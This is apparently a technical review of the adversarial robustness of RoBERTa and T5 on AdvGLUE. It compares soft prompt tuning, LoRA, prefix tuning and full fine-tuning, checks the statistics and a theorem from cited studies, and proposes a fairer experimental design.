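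Measuring word overlap can help decide between them. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) defines it as the number of distinct words that occur in both texts, divided by the number of distinct words in the shorter text. If RoBERTa relies on this cue, it should accept pairs with high overlap much more often than pairs with low overlap, whatever their correct label. PAWS offers a cleaner check because both its real and false paraphrases have high overlap.

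Checkpoints from different stages of tuning provide further evidence. If a prompt learns a cue from the training data, its accuracy on items that contradict the cue should fall as its clean accuracy rises, as it did in the experiments by Utama and colleagues. If the weakness was already in the frozen model, there is no reason to expect that pattern.

In the fourth test, the experimenter creates new adversarial examples by repeating the attacks and the transfer check with surrogates from another model family, then runs RoBERTa on the examples that survive. If RoBERTa's low scores came from its relationship to the original surrogates, they should now rise above 50%. A pretrained model of similar ability, such as T5, makes a fairer surrogate than a more convenient LSTM or CNN, because RoBERTa might do well on their failures simply by being a much better model.

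The number of surrogates should stay the same, because requiring an item to fool three models instead of one raises t for any model that shares their weaknesses. Using only one unrelated surrogate can also make a model look safer than it is. In the deepfake tests, attacks from a single source fooled another detector, on average, at most about 20% of the time. The rate was 64% when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if either attack from any eligible source worked, even though they excluded sources that shared the target's architecture or its full set of manipulated training images.

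Some models are also easier to fool than others, whatever the source of the attack. Yuan and colleagues correct for this by training a second copy of the tested model with a different seed and measuring how often attacks on one copy fool the other. They subtract this base rate from the transfer rate. Suppose a set of examples fools model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time, but the base rates are 90% for A and 60% for B. The examples fall 20 points short of the base rate for A and 10 points short for B, so they transfer better to B relative to the base rate. For prompt tuning, the two copies would be two soft prompts on the same frozen model. Their base rate would probably be high, since the model's weights are identical.

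The fourth test would be most informative for sentiment. T5 scores as low as RoBERTa on AdvSST-2, although none of the surrogates was a T5 model. If RoBERTa still scored that low on sentiment examples made against T5, its relationship to the surrogates could not be the main reason. A cue that both models learned from the SST-2 training reviews would then be a more likely explanation.

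## Comparing prompt tuning with other ways of adapting the same model

When RoBERTa with a soft prompt gets an adversarial item wrong, the cause may be the prompt or the frozen model. Ackermann and Ohmer tested only prompt tuning, so their scores can't show which. Finding out requires adapting the same model by other methods, such as full fine-tuning or LoRA, and testing it on the same items. If it still gets them wrong, the prompt is probably not the main problem.

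### Where the weakness might come from

Freezing the weights might protect the model. Pretraining covers far more varied text than any task dataset, including misspellings and odd phrasing, and full fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned from it. Lester and colleagues' overfitting argument also implies that freezing helps. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT, RoBERTa and GPT models often made them easier to attack even as their ordinary scores improved, which fits this view. If freezing does protect the model, prompt tuning should beat full fine-tuning on adversarial data.

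The opposite view is that having few trainable parameters makes an adapted model fragile, because a soft prompt can only use features that the frozen model already computes. If the model represents a split word such as "hu ge" badly, full fine-tuning could in principle correct the layers responsible, while a soft prompt has to compensate without changing them. On this view, full fine-tuning should be more robust than prompt tuning.

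A third possibility, which Ackermann and Ohmer suspect, is that the weakness arises in pretraining and no adaptation method removes it. If so, all the methods should do about equally badly, and changing the pretrained model should affect performance more than changing the method.

### Six methods on AdvGLUE

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct comparison in *Look Within or Look Beyond?*. They adapted RoBERTa to the GLUE tasks with six methods, selected the models that did best on clean validation data and tested them on AdvGLUE. Besides full fine-tuning, LoRA and prefix tuning, they used AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of LoRA's corrections during training; IA3, which learns vectors that scale the model's internal activations; and BitFit, which trains only the bias terms. The table gives the adversarial accuracy of RoBERTa-base, in per cent. MNLI has a matched version, with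 texts from the same sources as the training data, and a mismatched version, with texts from other sources.

| Method | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 34.6 | 39.5 | 42.1 | 31.5 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| LoRA | 39.2 | 39.7 | 37.2 | 27.3 | 19.8 | 22.2 |
| AdaLoRA | 39.2 | 34.6 | 41.9 | 19.8 | 17.9 | 27.2 |
| Prefix tuning | 43.9 | 42.3 | 48.0 | 23.1 | 24.7 | 25.9 |
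| IA3 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 36.5 | 31.4 | 27.2 | 25.9 |
| BitFit | 19.6 | 29.5 | 37.2 | 30.6 | 22.8 | 29.6 |

All 36 scores are below chance, which is 33% for MNLI and 50% for the other tasks, so below-chance accuracy is not unique to soft prompts. Ackermann and Ohmer's prompts scored 45.3%, 37.2% and 45.1% on the first three sets with the same model. Overall, that is no worse than full fine-tuning, although the two studies trained their models differently.

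Liu and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning is more robust, because it averages 36.6% over the six sets, compared with 34.7% for prefix tuning and 30.9% for LoRA. But prefix tuning beats full fine-tuning on SST-2, QQP and QNLI, and loses only on RTE and both versions of MNLI. LoRA and full fine-tuning both average 38.7% on SST-2, QQP and QNLI, so nearly all of LoRA's deficit comes from MNLI and RTE, and more than half comes from RTE alone.

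MNLI and RTE are both entailment tasks, so full fine-tuning may have a real advantage on entailment. Differences in clean accuracy don't explain the advantage, because LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on clean RTE (86.6% against 78.7%) but 20 points lower on the adversarial version.

The row labelled prefix tuning may actually report prompt tuning. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues describe the method as adding learned tokens to the model's input and cite Lester and colleagues, which would make it prompt tuning. Elsewhere they cite the paper that introduced prefix tuning. If the appendix is right, the row directly tests the method that Ackermann and Ohmer used. Otherwise, it tests a closely related method with more trainable parameters.

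### Checking that the rows share the same items

Liu and colleagues say they used the adversarial test set and averaged all results over five seeds, but their scores for the parameter-efficient methods don't fit that description. For RoBERTa-base on SST-2, QQP and QNLI, all 15 of these scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers on the small public development sets. For example, prefix tuning's 43.91% on SST-2 is 65 out of 148. An average over five runs would correspond to a whole number of correct answers only about one time in five, so these 15 scores probably come from single runs on the development sets.

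None of the three full fine-tuning scores fits this pattern. On SST-2, 51 right answers would give 34.46% and 52 would give 35.14%, but the reported score is 34.62%. It could be an average over the much larger test set, which has different items and a different mix of labels. The full fine-tuning scores may therefore come from different data than the scores in the other rows.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a safer comparison. They trained only the top six of RoBERTa-base's twelve layers and froze the rest, and the resulting scores do fit the development sets.

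| Method | SST-2, clean | SST-2, adversarial | QQP, clean | QQP, adversarial | QNLI, clean | QNLI, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top six layers | 92.8 | 33.8 | 90.9 | 39.7 | 90.8 | 35.1 |
| Prefix tuning | 95.0 | 43.9 | 89.4 | 42.3 | 93.0 | 48.0 |

Prefix tuning got 169 of the 374 adversarial items right and the six-layer model got 133, a difference of 9.6 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent. This lead is some evidence that freezing the weights helps on these three tasks. But prefix tuning was the best of five parameter-efficient methods, so some of its lead is probably luck. BitFit, which also freezes nearly all the weights, got only 107 right.

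### The theorem on sensitivity to perturbation

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that parameter-efficient methods are more sensitive to perturbation than full fine-tuning. They write the adapted weights as θ = θ₀ + PΦ, where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, Φ for the few trainable numbers, and P for a matrix that turns those numbers into weight changes. Full fine-tuning can change the weights in any direction, and a parameter-efficient method only in the directions that P allows. If g is the gradient of the loss and H the matrix of its second derivatives, then a small change Δ in the weights gives

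L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Add a disturbance ε to the gradient, so that g becomes g + ε.
2. Let full fine-tuning move to the new minimum, Δ = −H⁻¹(g + ε). The part of the loss change that depends only on ε is taken to be ½εᵀH⁻¹ε.
3. For a parameter-efficient method, split ε into a part ε∥ that lies in the allowed directions and a part ε⊥ at right angles to them. The method can respond only to ε∥, and the loss change is taken to be ½ε∥ᵀH_Φ⁺ε∥ + ε⊥ᵀg, where H_Φ = PᵀHP and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse.
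4. Conclude that the change in step 3 is always larger than the change in step 2.

The disturbance in this argument affects the gradient during training, and the weights adjust to it. AdvGLUE changes only the input text, after training has fixed the weights. Even a correct proof would therefore not establish how a trained model responds to a typo.

Step 4 is also wrong. A counterexample is a model with two weights, where H has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, and the parameter-efficient method changes only the first weight. If ε = (1, 0), the disturbance lies entirely in the allowed direction. The top-left entry of H⁻¹ is 2/3, so full fine-tuning's loss change is ½ × 2/3 ≈ 0.33. H_Φ is 2, so the parameter-efficient method's loss change is ½ × 1/2 = 0.25, which is smaller. The extra term ε⊥ᵀg doesn't make the result hold, because it changes sign when ε⊥ is reversed and so can't be positive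 for every disturbance.

The formula for the weights doesn't apply to prompt tuning either, because a soft prompt adds rows to the input and changes no weights. LoRA does change the weights, but it trains both matrices in its correction BA, which has the form PΦ only if one of them stays fixed.

Prefix tuning beats full fine-tuning on three of the six sets, although full fine-tuning should win on all six if the theorem describes adversarial text. Training more parameters doesn't reliably make the model more robust either. When Liu and colleagues trained only the top layer, the top three, the top six or all the weights of RoBERTa-base, average adversarial accuracy was 36.4%, 31.8%, 32.3% and 36.6%. Raising LoRA's rank made little difference. The parameter-efficient methods also differ greatly from one another, with BitFit and prefix tuning 24 points apart on SST-2.

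On five adversarial versions of the question-answering dataset SQuAD, RoBERTa-base had an average F1 of 79.2 with full fine-tuning and 77.3 with LoRA. But full fine-tuning was already 3.0 points ahead on clean SQuAD, so its F1 fell by more under attack, 10.7 points compared with 9.7 for LoRA. With RoBERTa-large, F1 fell by 9.4 points for both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and by 9.2 for prefix tuning. Prefix tuning on RoBERTa-base had a larger drop of 13.1 points, which is the clearest sign in these results that training a small set of parameters can be a handicap.

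A 2025 master's thesis by Ajinkya More at Purdue University Fort Wayne reportedly reached the opposite conclusion about LoRA. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) cite it as showing that methods like LoRA withstand noise and adversarial changes better than full fine-tuning. They don't give the thesis's scores or describe its attacks, so their citation adds little evidence by itself. The two conclusions are easy to reconcile, because in Liu and colleagues' own results LoRA is worse than full fine-tuning, equal to it or slightly better, depending on the tasks and on whether the measure is the score or the drop in score.

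### A larger RoBERTa

Changing the model's size had a more consistent effect than changing the method. The table gives the average adversarial accuracy on SST-2, QQP and QNLI for five of the methods.

| Method | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 38.7 | 56.2 | 17.5 |
| LoRA | 38.7 | 57.7 | 19.0 |
| AdaLoRA | 38.6 | 56.8 | 18.2 |
| Prefix tuning | 44.7 | 56.0 | 11.3 |
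| BitFit | 28.7 | 55.7 | 26.9 |

The methods' scores span 16 points on the base model but only two on the large one. Thirteen of the 15 scores for RoBERTa-large are above 50%, and the exceptions are AdaLoRA (47.4%) and prefix tuning (48.7%) on QQP. The QQP scores above 50% are weak evidence of ability, because LoRA and BitFit both reached 59.0%, the same as answering "not equivalent" to every pair. The gains on SST-2 and QNLI are more convincing because the labels there are nearly balanced.

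The way AdvGLUE's items were selected can't easily explain RoBERTa-large's advantage over RoBERTa-base. The surrogate models were apparently large, so the items should be biased against RoBERTa-large at least as much as against RoBERTa-base.

Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, found the same trend in ALBERT, another encoder-only model. With one training procedure, accuracy on AdvSST-2 rose from 34.2% for the smallest version (12 million parameters) to 54.1% for the largest (235 million), while clean accuracy rose only from 85.6% to 94.0%. In a comparison of three encoders of roughly similar size, BERT-large scored 29.9% on AdvSST-2 and RoBERTa-large scored 58.8%, although models of both kinds were used as surrogates to create the adversarial examples.

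These results favour the view that the pretrained model matters most, but "pretraining" is too imprecise a description of the cause. RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large were pretrained on the same text, so the difference between them must come from the size of the network rather than the data.

All six methods learned from the same GLUE examples and could have picked up the same misleading cues, so failure under every method doesn't prove that the weakness existed before task training. A useful control would be to retrain every method on data in which those cues no longer predict the label. The adversarial scores should all rise if the weakness came from the cues, but barely change if it came from the way the pretrained model handles strange text.

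### Earlier studies of written prompts

Several 2023 studies with "prompt" in the title are about prompts made of ordinary words, and most of their models had all their weights trained. Their results don't carry over directly to soft prompts on a frozen model.

Nookala and colleagues updated all the weights of the largest version of ALBERT, using 64 labelled examples per class and a template with a blank for the label. They compared this with full fine-tuning on the whole training set. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks and the relative drop, which is the lost accuracy divided by the clean accuracy.

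| Training | Clean | AdvGLUE | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, new output layer | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3% |
| 64 per class, new output layer | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1% |
| 64 per class, template with worked examples (LM-BFF) | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9% |
| 64 per class, several templates (PET) | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2% |
| 64 per class, templates and unlabelled data (iPET) | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1% |

The study concludes that the basic template method is less robust than full-data training, but that using several templates or unlabelled data makes it more robust. This conclusion depends on the relative drop in accuracy on adversarial data, which favours models that had little accuracy to lose. The model with a new output layer and 64 examples per class has the smallest drop because its accuracy was poor from the start. On RTE it fell only from 56.9% to 53.3%, but 56.9% is already close to guessing.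 Full-data training has the highest average accuracy on adversarial data.

Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, also trained every weight, but they used full datasets and ran the attack anew against each model. They compared two ways of classifying text with RoBERTa-base. The usual way adds an output layer, or head, with random initial weights. Their way adds a template with a blank to the text and compares the probabilities of label words, as Ackermann and Ohmer's procedure does. On SST-2, the two models were about equally accurate on clean text (93.6% and 93.9%), but under the TextFooler attack accuracy fell to 40.2% for the model with the new head and 46.9% for the one with the template.

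The gap was larger on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and Raman and colleagues used that dataset to test the parts of the method separately and find out why. They trained all the weights of every model in this table.

| Model | Clean | After TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| New two-layer head | 80.6 | 28.2 |
| New head without its 768 by 768 layer | 81.3 | 37.4 |
| Label words instead of a head, no template | 82.4 | 36.5 |
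| Label words and one template | 81.9 | 35.9 |
| Label words and four templates, averaged | 82.0 | 42.9 |

Removing the large random layer helps as much as adding a template does. Raman and colleagues suggest that training random weights on top of a pretrained model distorts its features. Averaging four templates accounts for the other half of the gain. The meaning of the label words hardly matters, since "jack" and "john" worked nearly as well. The template's advantage disappeared on a RoBERTa without pretraining, so the advantage seems to depend on keeping the task close to the pretraining task.

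Ordinary full fine-tuning of RoBERTa adds a new head, while a soft prompt does not need one, which complicates comparisons between the two. The soft prompt could do better even if freezing the weights made no difference. The same problem arises under domain shift, where Raman and colleagues' template models were about two points more accurate than models with a new head when moved between sentiment datasets. Lester and colleagues' results avoid it because T5 outputs labels as text under both methods.

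*Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) compares AutoPrompt with training all of RoBERTa-large's weights using a handwritten template. AutoPrompt keeps the model frozen and searches the vocabulary for prompt tokens that make it fill in a blank correctly. With 200 training examples, AutoPrompt reached 68.3% on CB, a small entailment dataset, and 37.7% on MNLI. Training the weights with the handwritten template reached 95.1% and 65.5%.

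The searched prompts were themselves brittle. Shuffling their tokens lowered accuracy on CB from 68.3% to 54.2%, while shuffling the handwritten ones lowered it only from 95.1% to 92.7%. Searched prompts from one dataset also did badly on the other. When Ishibashi and colleagues rewrote test sentences by hand, both methods lost fairly little accuracy if the changes kept the label. Changes that reversed the label lowered the trained model's accuracy much more than AutoPrompt's, and they take this as a sign that AutoPrompt is more robust. But AutoPrompt's accuracy on MNLI was only about four points above chance before any change, so it had little room to fall.

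### Designing a fair comparison

An experiment has to vary one thing at a time to show whether prompt tuning itself causes the failures. Every method should start from the same checkpoint, use the same training examples, and be run with several seeds. Four conditions would distinguish between most of the explanations.

| Condition | Pretrained weights | How the model gives its label |
|---|---|---|
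| Soft prompt | Frozen | Label words |
| LoRA at several ranks | Frozen, with a learned correction | Label words |
| Full fine-tuning, no new head | Trained | Label words |
| Full fine-tuning, new head | Trained | New output layer |

The last two rows show the effect of the head. Comparing the soft prompt with full fine-tuning through label words separates the effect of prompt tuning from that of the head. Including LoRA shows whether robustness changes steadily with the number of trained parameters. Running every method on both RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large would show whether the differences shrink with model size, provided all rows are known to use the same test items. The full AdvGLUE test set is the better choice for this, and the answers should be compared item by item.

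The methods being compared also need to have the same clean accuracy. Li (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning*, found a trade-off between accuracy and robustness across seven ways of fine-tuning image models, so a method can look robust only because it learned the task less well. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy doesn't solve this, as the near-chance models of Nookala and colleagues show. Raman and colleagues instead trained each method on different fractions of the data, from 0.05% to 10%, and plotted accuracy under attack against clean accuracy. Two methods can then be compared by the gap between their curves at the same clean accuracy. On BoolQ, the template models stayed ahead by this measure. For AdvGLUE, a simpler check is to count only the items whose unaltered originals both models get right.

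Comparisons on a fixed test set also need an adaptive attack, because items that fooled fully fine-tuned surrogates may be harder for full fine-tuning than for a soft prompt. The attack must have the same limits for every method. Under TextFooler on SST-2, fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base kept 40.2% accuracy in Raman and colleagues' study but only 7.8% in Wang and Lin's. The most likely reason is that the two studies had different rules about which substitutions were allowed, and the 32-point gap is far larger than most differences between adaptation methods.

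Human readers should check a sample of the altered texts from each condition. When Raman and colleagues showed graduate students texts that had fooled their most robust model, the students were 74% accurate, compared with 85% on unaltered texts, so some of the attacks had probably changed the right answer. If one method forces the attacker to make more drastic changes, more of its apparent errors will come from texts whose right answer has changed.

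The experimenter can then test each model on the adversarial examples made against the other. If most of the examples cause errors in both the prompt-tuned and the fully fine-tuned model, the weakness comes from the checkpoint and task data they share. If examples made against the soft prompt rarely cause errors in the fully fine-tuned model, and direct attacks on that model also succeed less often than direct attacks on the prompt-tuned one, then prompt tuning adds a weakness of its own.

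## Comparing encoder-only and encoder-decoder models fairly

With soft prompts, T5 beat RoBERTa by 22 points on AdvQQP and 15 on AdvQNLI, and tied with it on AdvSST-2. T5 is an encoder-decoder model and RoBERTa is encoder-only, but they also differ in many other ways, several of which could explain T5's lead.

| | RoBERTa-base | T5-base |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE surrogates from the same family | Two of three | None |
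| Parameters | 125 million | 223 million |
| Layers | 12 in the encoder | 12 in the encoder, 12 in the decoder |
| Pretraining text | Books, Wikipedia, news, web pages | Web pages, plus labelled tasks in the original release |
| Pretraining task | Fill in masked tokens | Write out missing stretches of text |
| Source of the label | A blank in the input | The decoder's output |

T5's activations are also much sparser, which matters mainly for the neuron-level evidence.

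Size could account for a good part of T5's average lead of 12 points with soft prompts. In Liu and colleagues' results, going from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) raised average accuracy on the same three tasks by 11 points with prefix tuning and 19 with LoRA. If every doubling of the parameters adds the same number of points, T5-base's extra parameters would add about 6 points based on the prefix-tuning results and about 11 based on the LoRA results. This crude estimate probably overstates the effect of size, because T5's encoder has the same depth and width as RoBERTa-base. T5's extra parameters are in the decoder, which receives the text only through the encoder's output.

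### Which T5 it was

Only the original release of T5, not the later T5.1.1, had trained on labelled GLUE data. Ackermann and Ohmer don't say which release they used, but their parameter count of 223 million nearly settles the question:

- the 12 encoder layers have about 85 million parameters;
- the 12 decoder layers have about 113 million;
- the vocabulary table has 32,128 × 768, or about 25 million.

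The original T5 has 223 million parameters, with one vocabulary table for both input and output. T5.1.1 has about 248 million because it adds a separate output table. Unless the reported count was copied from another source, the experiments used the original T5.

Their T5 had therefore already been trained on labelled SST-2, QQP and QNLI examples, with all its weights updated. RoBERTa learned those tasks only through the 76,800 parameters of its prompt. This difference could bias the comparison in either direction, because the earlier training may have made T5 more robust or may have taught it the same misleading cues that the surrogates learned from GLUE. Repeating the experiment with T5.1.1, after the further pretraining that Lester and colleagues recommend, would remove the difference.

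### Fully fine-tuned models on AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested six fully fine-tuned models, all encoder-only except T5, on the AdvGLUE test set. They trained RoBERTa-large and T5-Large (770 million parameters) with the same learning rate, batch sizes and number of epochs, so the training recipe does not confound the comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the matched and mismatched versions for MNLI. The overall average uses the mean of accuracy and F1 for QQP.

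| Model | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | RTE | MNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 57.9 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 79.0 | 55.4 | 60.9 |
| ALBERT | 66.8 | 56.4 | 63.8 | 73.0 | 48.0 | 59.2 |
| T5 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 43.7 | 56.8 |
| RoBERTa | 58.5 | 57.1 | 52.5 | 45.4 | 45.2 | 50.2 |
| ELECTRA | 58.6 | 61.4 | 57.5 | 23.0 | 17.4 | 41.7 |
| BERT | 33.0 | 37.9 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 27.9 | 33.7 |
| Majority rate | 58.5 | 70.4 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 37.9 | |

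T5 scores 6.6 points higher than RoBERTa on average, but two encoder-only models score higher than T5. The encoder-only models range from 33.7% to 60.9%, and T5 is well inside that range. Because T5 is the only encoder-decoder model in the table, the results can't separate the effect of its architecture from the effects of its other characteristics.

More than half of T5's lead comes from RTE, which has only 304 test items. Scores on RTE also depend heavily on training. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large with SMART, a method that penalises abrupt changes in the model's output, and it scored 70.4% on RTE. That was 25 points more than the same model scored with ordinary fine-tuning, and 8 more than T5.

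On SST-2, QQP and QNLI, the tasks that Ackermann and Ohmer used, T5's average lead is only 4.4 points. This is only loosely comparable with their 12-point gap, because the models are larger and the test items differ. On SST-2, T5 got 860 of 1,420 answers right and RoBERTa got 831, one more than a model would get by answering "positive" every time.

### T5's score on the paraphrase set

The AdvQQP test set has 125 equivalent and 297 non-equivalent pairs, so always answering "non-equivalent" would give 70.4% accuracy. T5's 63.0% looks poor by comparison, but using its accuracy and F1 to calculate how many pairs it accepted as equivalent, as for the soft prompts, leads to a different assessment.

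| Model | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 98 (78%) | 129 (43%) | 67.5 |
| DeBERTa | 77 (62%) | 119 (40%) | 60.8 |
| ELECTRA | 60 (48%) | 98 (33%) | 57.5 |
| RoBERTa | 65 (52%) | 121 (41%) | 55.6 |
| ALBERT | 44 (35%) | 103 (35%) | 50.3 |
| BERT | 26 (21%) | 163 (55%) | 33.0 |

T5 scores below the majority rate because it labels too many pairs as paraphrases, but it separates paraphrases from non-paraphrases better than any other model here. Its balanced accuracy is 12 points above RoBERTa's, which is more than three standard errors if the items are independent. ALBERT has a higher overall average than T5, but it labels both kinds of pair as paraphrases equally often, so it shows no ability to tell them apart on this set.

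This is the best evidence in the AdvGLUE results that T5 has a real advantage over RoBERTa on one of the three tasks, but it doesn't identify the cause. Wang, Xu and colleagues don't say which release of T5 they used. If they used the original, the model had already trained on QQP before they fine-tuned it.

### Where T5 gains and where it doesn't

Wang, Xu and colleagues also report scores by type of attack. Each score is averaged over the tasks that include that type, so the chance level differs between rows, but readers can still compare models within a row.

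| Attack type | RoBERTa | T5 | T5's lead | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms from word embeddings | 56.5 | 60.0 | 3.5 | 65.1 |
| Typos | 57.2 | 67.9 | 10.8 | 74.9 |
| Substitutes suggested by BERT | 60.5 | 64.6 | 4.1 | 68.0 |
| Synonyms from a knowledge base | 49.8 | 59.8 | 10.0 | 65.3 |
| Combined word changes | 55.9 | 58.5 | 2.6 | 62.5 |
| Syntactic changes | 50.5 | 50.5 | 0.0 | 57.4 |
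| Distracting text | 41.9 | 42.2 | 0.3 | 47.2 |
| CheckList | 37.8 | 69.0 | 31.2 | 45.1 |
| StressTest (numerical) | 28.4 | 23.2 | −5.2 | 52.1 |
| ANLI | 16.6 | 17.1 | 0.5 | 22.8 |
| AdvSQuAD | 35.1 | 52.6 | 17.5 | 54.4 |

T5's lead varies widely and is largest on CheckList, whose items test whether a model understands negation and the order of events. In one item, the model must decide whether "Is Alfred Kennedy an analyst?" means the same as "Is Alfred Kennedy becoming an analyst?". CheckList items make up 8% to 15% of the SST-2, QQP and QNLI test sets. If T5 leads by the same margin on these items in all three tasks, they account for about 3.6 points of its 4.4-point overall lead.

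T5's 31-point lead on the 303 CheckList items could come from a handful of sentence patterns. CheckList produces its items by filling names and adjectives into templates, so a model that handles one template correctly may get dozens of items right at once. The lead is therefore weaker evidence than the same lead on 303 unrelated items, which would be far larger than chance could explain.

A model can nearly match T5 on CheckList without a decoder. RoBERTa-large, an encoder-only model, scored 66.9% after training with FreeLB, which adds small disturbances to the word embeddings. That is 29 points more than it scored with ordinary fine-tuning.

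The reversal on StressTest, whose items require reasoning about numbers, is much weaker evidence because it is a difference of 10 answers out of 194, little more than one standard error.

### Architecture or closeness to the surrogates

An encoder-decoder model could plausibly resist attacks better. T5's decoder adds 12 more layers, which can draw on the encoder's output at every position before the model produces a label. Ackermann and Ohmer cite earlier work showing that a model can discard much of the encoder's output before it reaches the decoder without doing worse. If the output is that redundant, the decoder may still have enough information to produce the right label when an attack damages a word.

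However, RoBERTa also predicts the label from a position that can attend to the whole text, so it isn't obvious that the decoder adds much. The results don't follow a simple architectural pattern either, since T5 does no better than RoBERTa on AdvSST-2 with soft prompts and slightly worse on MNLI with full fine-tuning.

Ackermann and Ohmer favour the other explanation, that T5 is less closely related to the surrogates. The two model families that served as surrogates do have the lowest averages on SST-2, QQP and QNLI. BERT averages 36.9% and RoBERTa 56.0%, while the other four models average between 58.7% and 62.4%. If the ranking were random, BERT and RoBERTa would take the bottom two places one time in 15. But BERT is also the weakest of the six on clean data, so its last place can be explained without its relation to the surrogates.

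The breakdown by attack type fits this account less well. Closeness to the surrogates should matter most for word and syntactic changes, because those items had to fool all three surrogates. T5 leads RoBERTa by an average of 5.2 points on these six attack types, but its leads are larger on CheckList and AdvSQuAD, whose items officially did not go through that filter. The mismatch would be smaller if the builders filtered those items too without reporting it.

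ALBERT's results on AdvGLUE are a problem for both explanations. The model is encoder-only and closely related to BERT, yet it averages 66.9% on the six filtered types, compared with 60.2% for T5 and 55.1% for RoBERTa.

Closeness probably explains some of T5's lead with soft prompts, since related models share weaknesses. The results can all be explained without architecture, but they don't rule out its influence, because T5 is the only encoder-decoder model tested and its other differences from RoBERTa could be hiding an effect in either direction.

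### Direct attacks on T5

Generating new attacks against each model would remove the bias from the surrogates. In *ProTransformer*, Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran TextFooler against T5-Large on SST-2, letting it alter only the written instruction that accompanies the review. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 29.7% when the attack could change 12 words, but this doesn't measure robustness to changes in the review itself.

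| Words changed in the instruction | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5's accuracy | 89.1 | 89.1 | 73.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 |

Each score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 101 reviews, so its standard error is up to 5 points. The final score is well below chance, perhaps because T5 often fails to write a valid label once the instruction makes no sense. A soft prompt has no words for TextFooler to replace, so this result is only weak evidence of how T5 with a soft prompt would perform on an altered review.

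Hou and colleagues attacked the input text of several encoder-only models, and the results show why an architecture should not be judged by one dataset. Under the TextFooler attack, BERT kept 19.7% accuracy on news topics and RoBERTa kept 13.0%. On full film reviews, RoBERTa did better, with 23.7% to BERT's 11.8%.

The limits on an attack can affect accuracy more than the choice of model does. On news topics, ALBERT kept 64.7% accuracy when TextFooler could change at most 10% of the words, and 20.6% when it could change any number. Raising the required similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9 increased ALBERT's accuracy from 20.6% to 79.0%. Raman and colleagues capped the changes at 10% of the words on every dataset except news topics, where they allowed 30%. A score for T5 from one study therefore can't be fairly compared with a score for RoBERTa from another.

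Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) make a badly flawed comparison of this kind in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*. They conclude that RoBERTa-base and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions, are highly robust, because no attack on either succeeded. But they attacked Flan-T5 with TextFooler and RoBERTa with BERT-ATTACK. Flan-T5's clean accuracy was only 35%, and they report RoBERTa's as 35% in one table and 20% in another.

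An attack can succeed only on items that the model classifies correctly before the attack. In the more detailed RoBERTa table, the model got only seven of 20 items right, and none of the attacks on those seven succeeded. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. BERT is described in the study as vulnerable, but its accuracy on SST-2 was 48% before the attack, so it had apparently not learned the task. The study therefore can't be used to rank the three models.

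### Tests without surrogates

Another way to avoid the surrogates is to alter the text by fixed rules, without using a model. Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, did this with BERT-base, T5-base and GPT-2, a decoder-only model that reads text from left to right and predicts the next token. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 on GLUE and took fine-tuned versions of BERT from Hugging Face, an online model library. They altered the texts in eight ways, such as dropping nouns, swapping words and changing characters.

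They measure robustness as accuracy on the altered text divided by accuracy on the clean text, and they rank GPT-2 first, T5 second and BERT third. This ratio favors models with low clean accuracy because they have little accuracy to lose. The table therefore shows accuracy on the altered text, calculated by multiplying the ratio by clean accuracy, for the most damaging change, in which each character had a 10% chance of being replaced.

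| Task | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94 → 79 | 91 → 79 | 94 → 79 |
| QQP | 89 → 78 | 88 → 83 | 89 → 83 |
| MRPC | 83 → 36 | 72 → 70 | 86 → 56 |

GPT-2 ranks first in large part because of tasks that it had barely learned. Its accuracy on MRPC barely fell, with a ratio of 0.97, but its clean accuracy of 72% is only slightly better than always answering "paraphrase", so it may simply have kept giving that answer. On RTE its clean accuracy was 57%, and some changes raised it.

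T5 and BERT are level on sentiment, and T5 is about 5 points ahead on QQP. Ackermann and Ohmer found a similar pattern with soft prompts, a tie on AdvSST-2 and a T5 lead on AdvQQP. The comparison of T5 and BERT used random character changes, made without a surrogate model, so T5's advantage on paraphrases may not be due entirely to how AdvGLUE selected its items. But the evidence is thin, because BERT is weaker than RoBERTa, random character changes are not a targeted attack, and the three models differ in size and pretraining.

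### Models with matched pretraining

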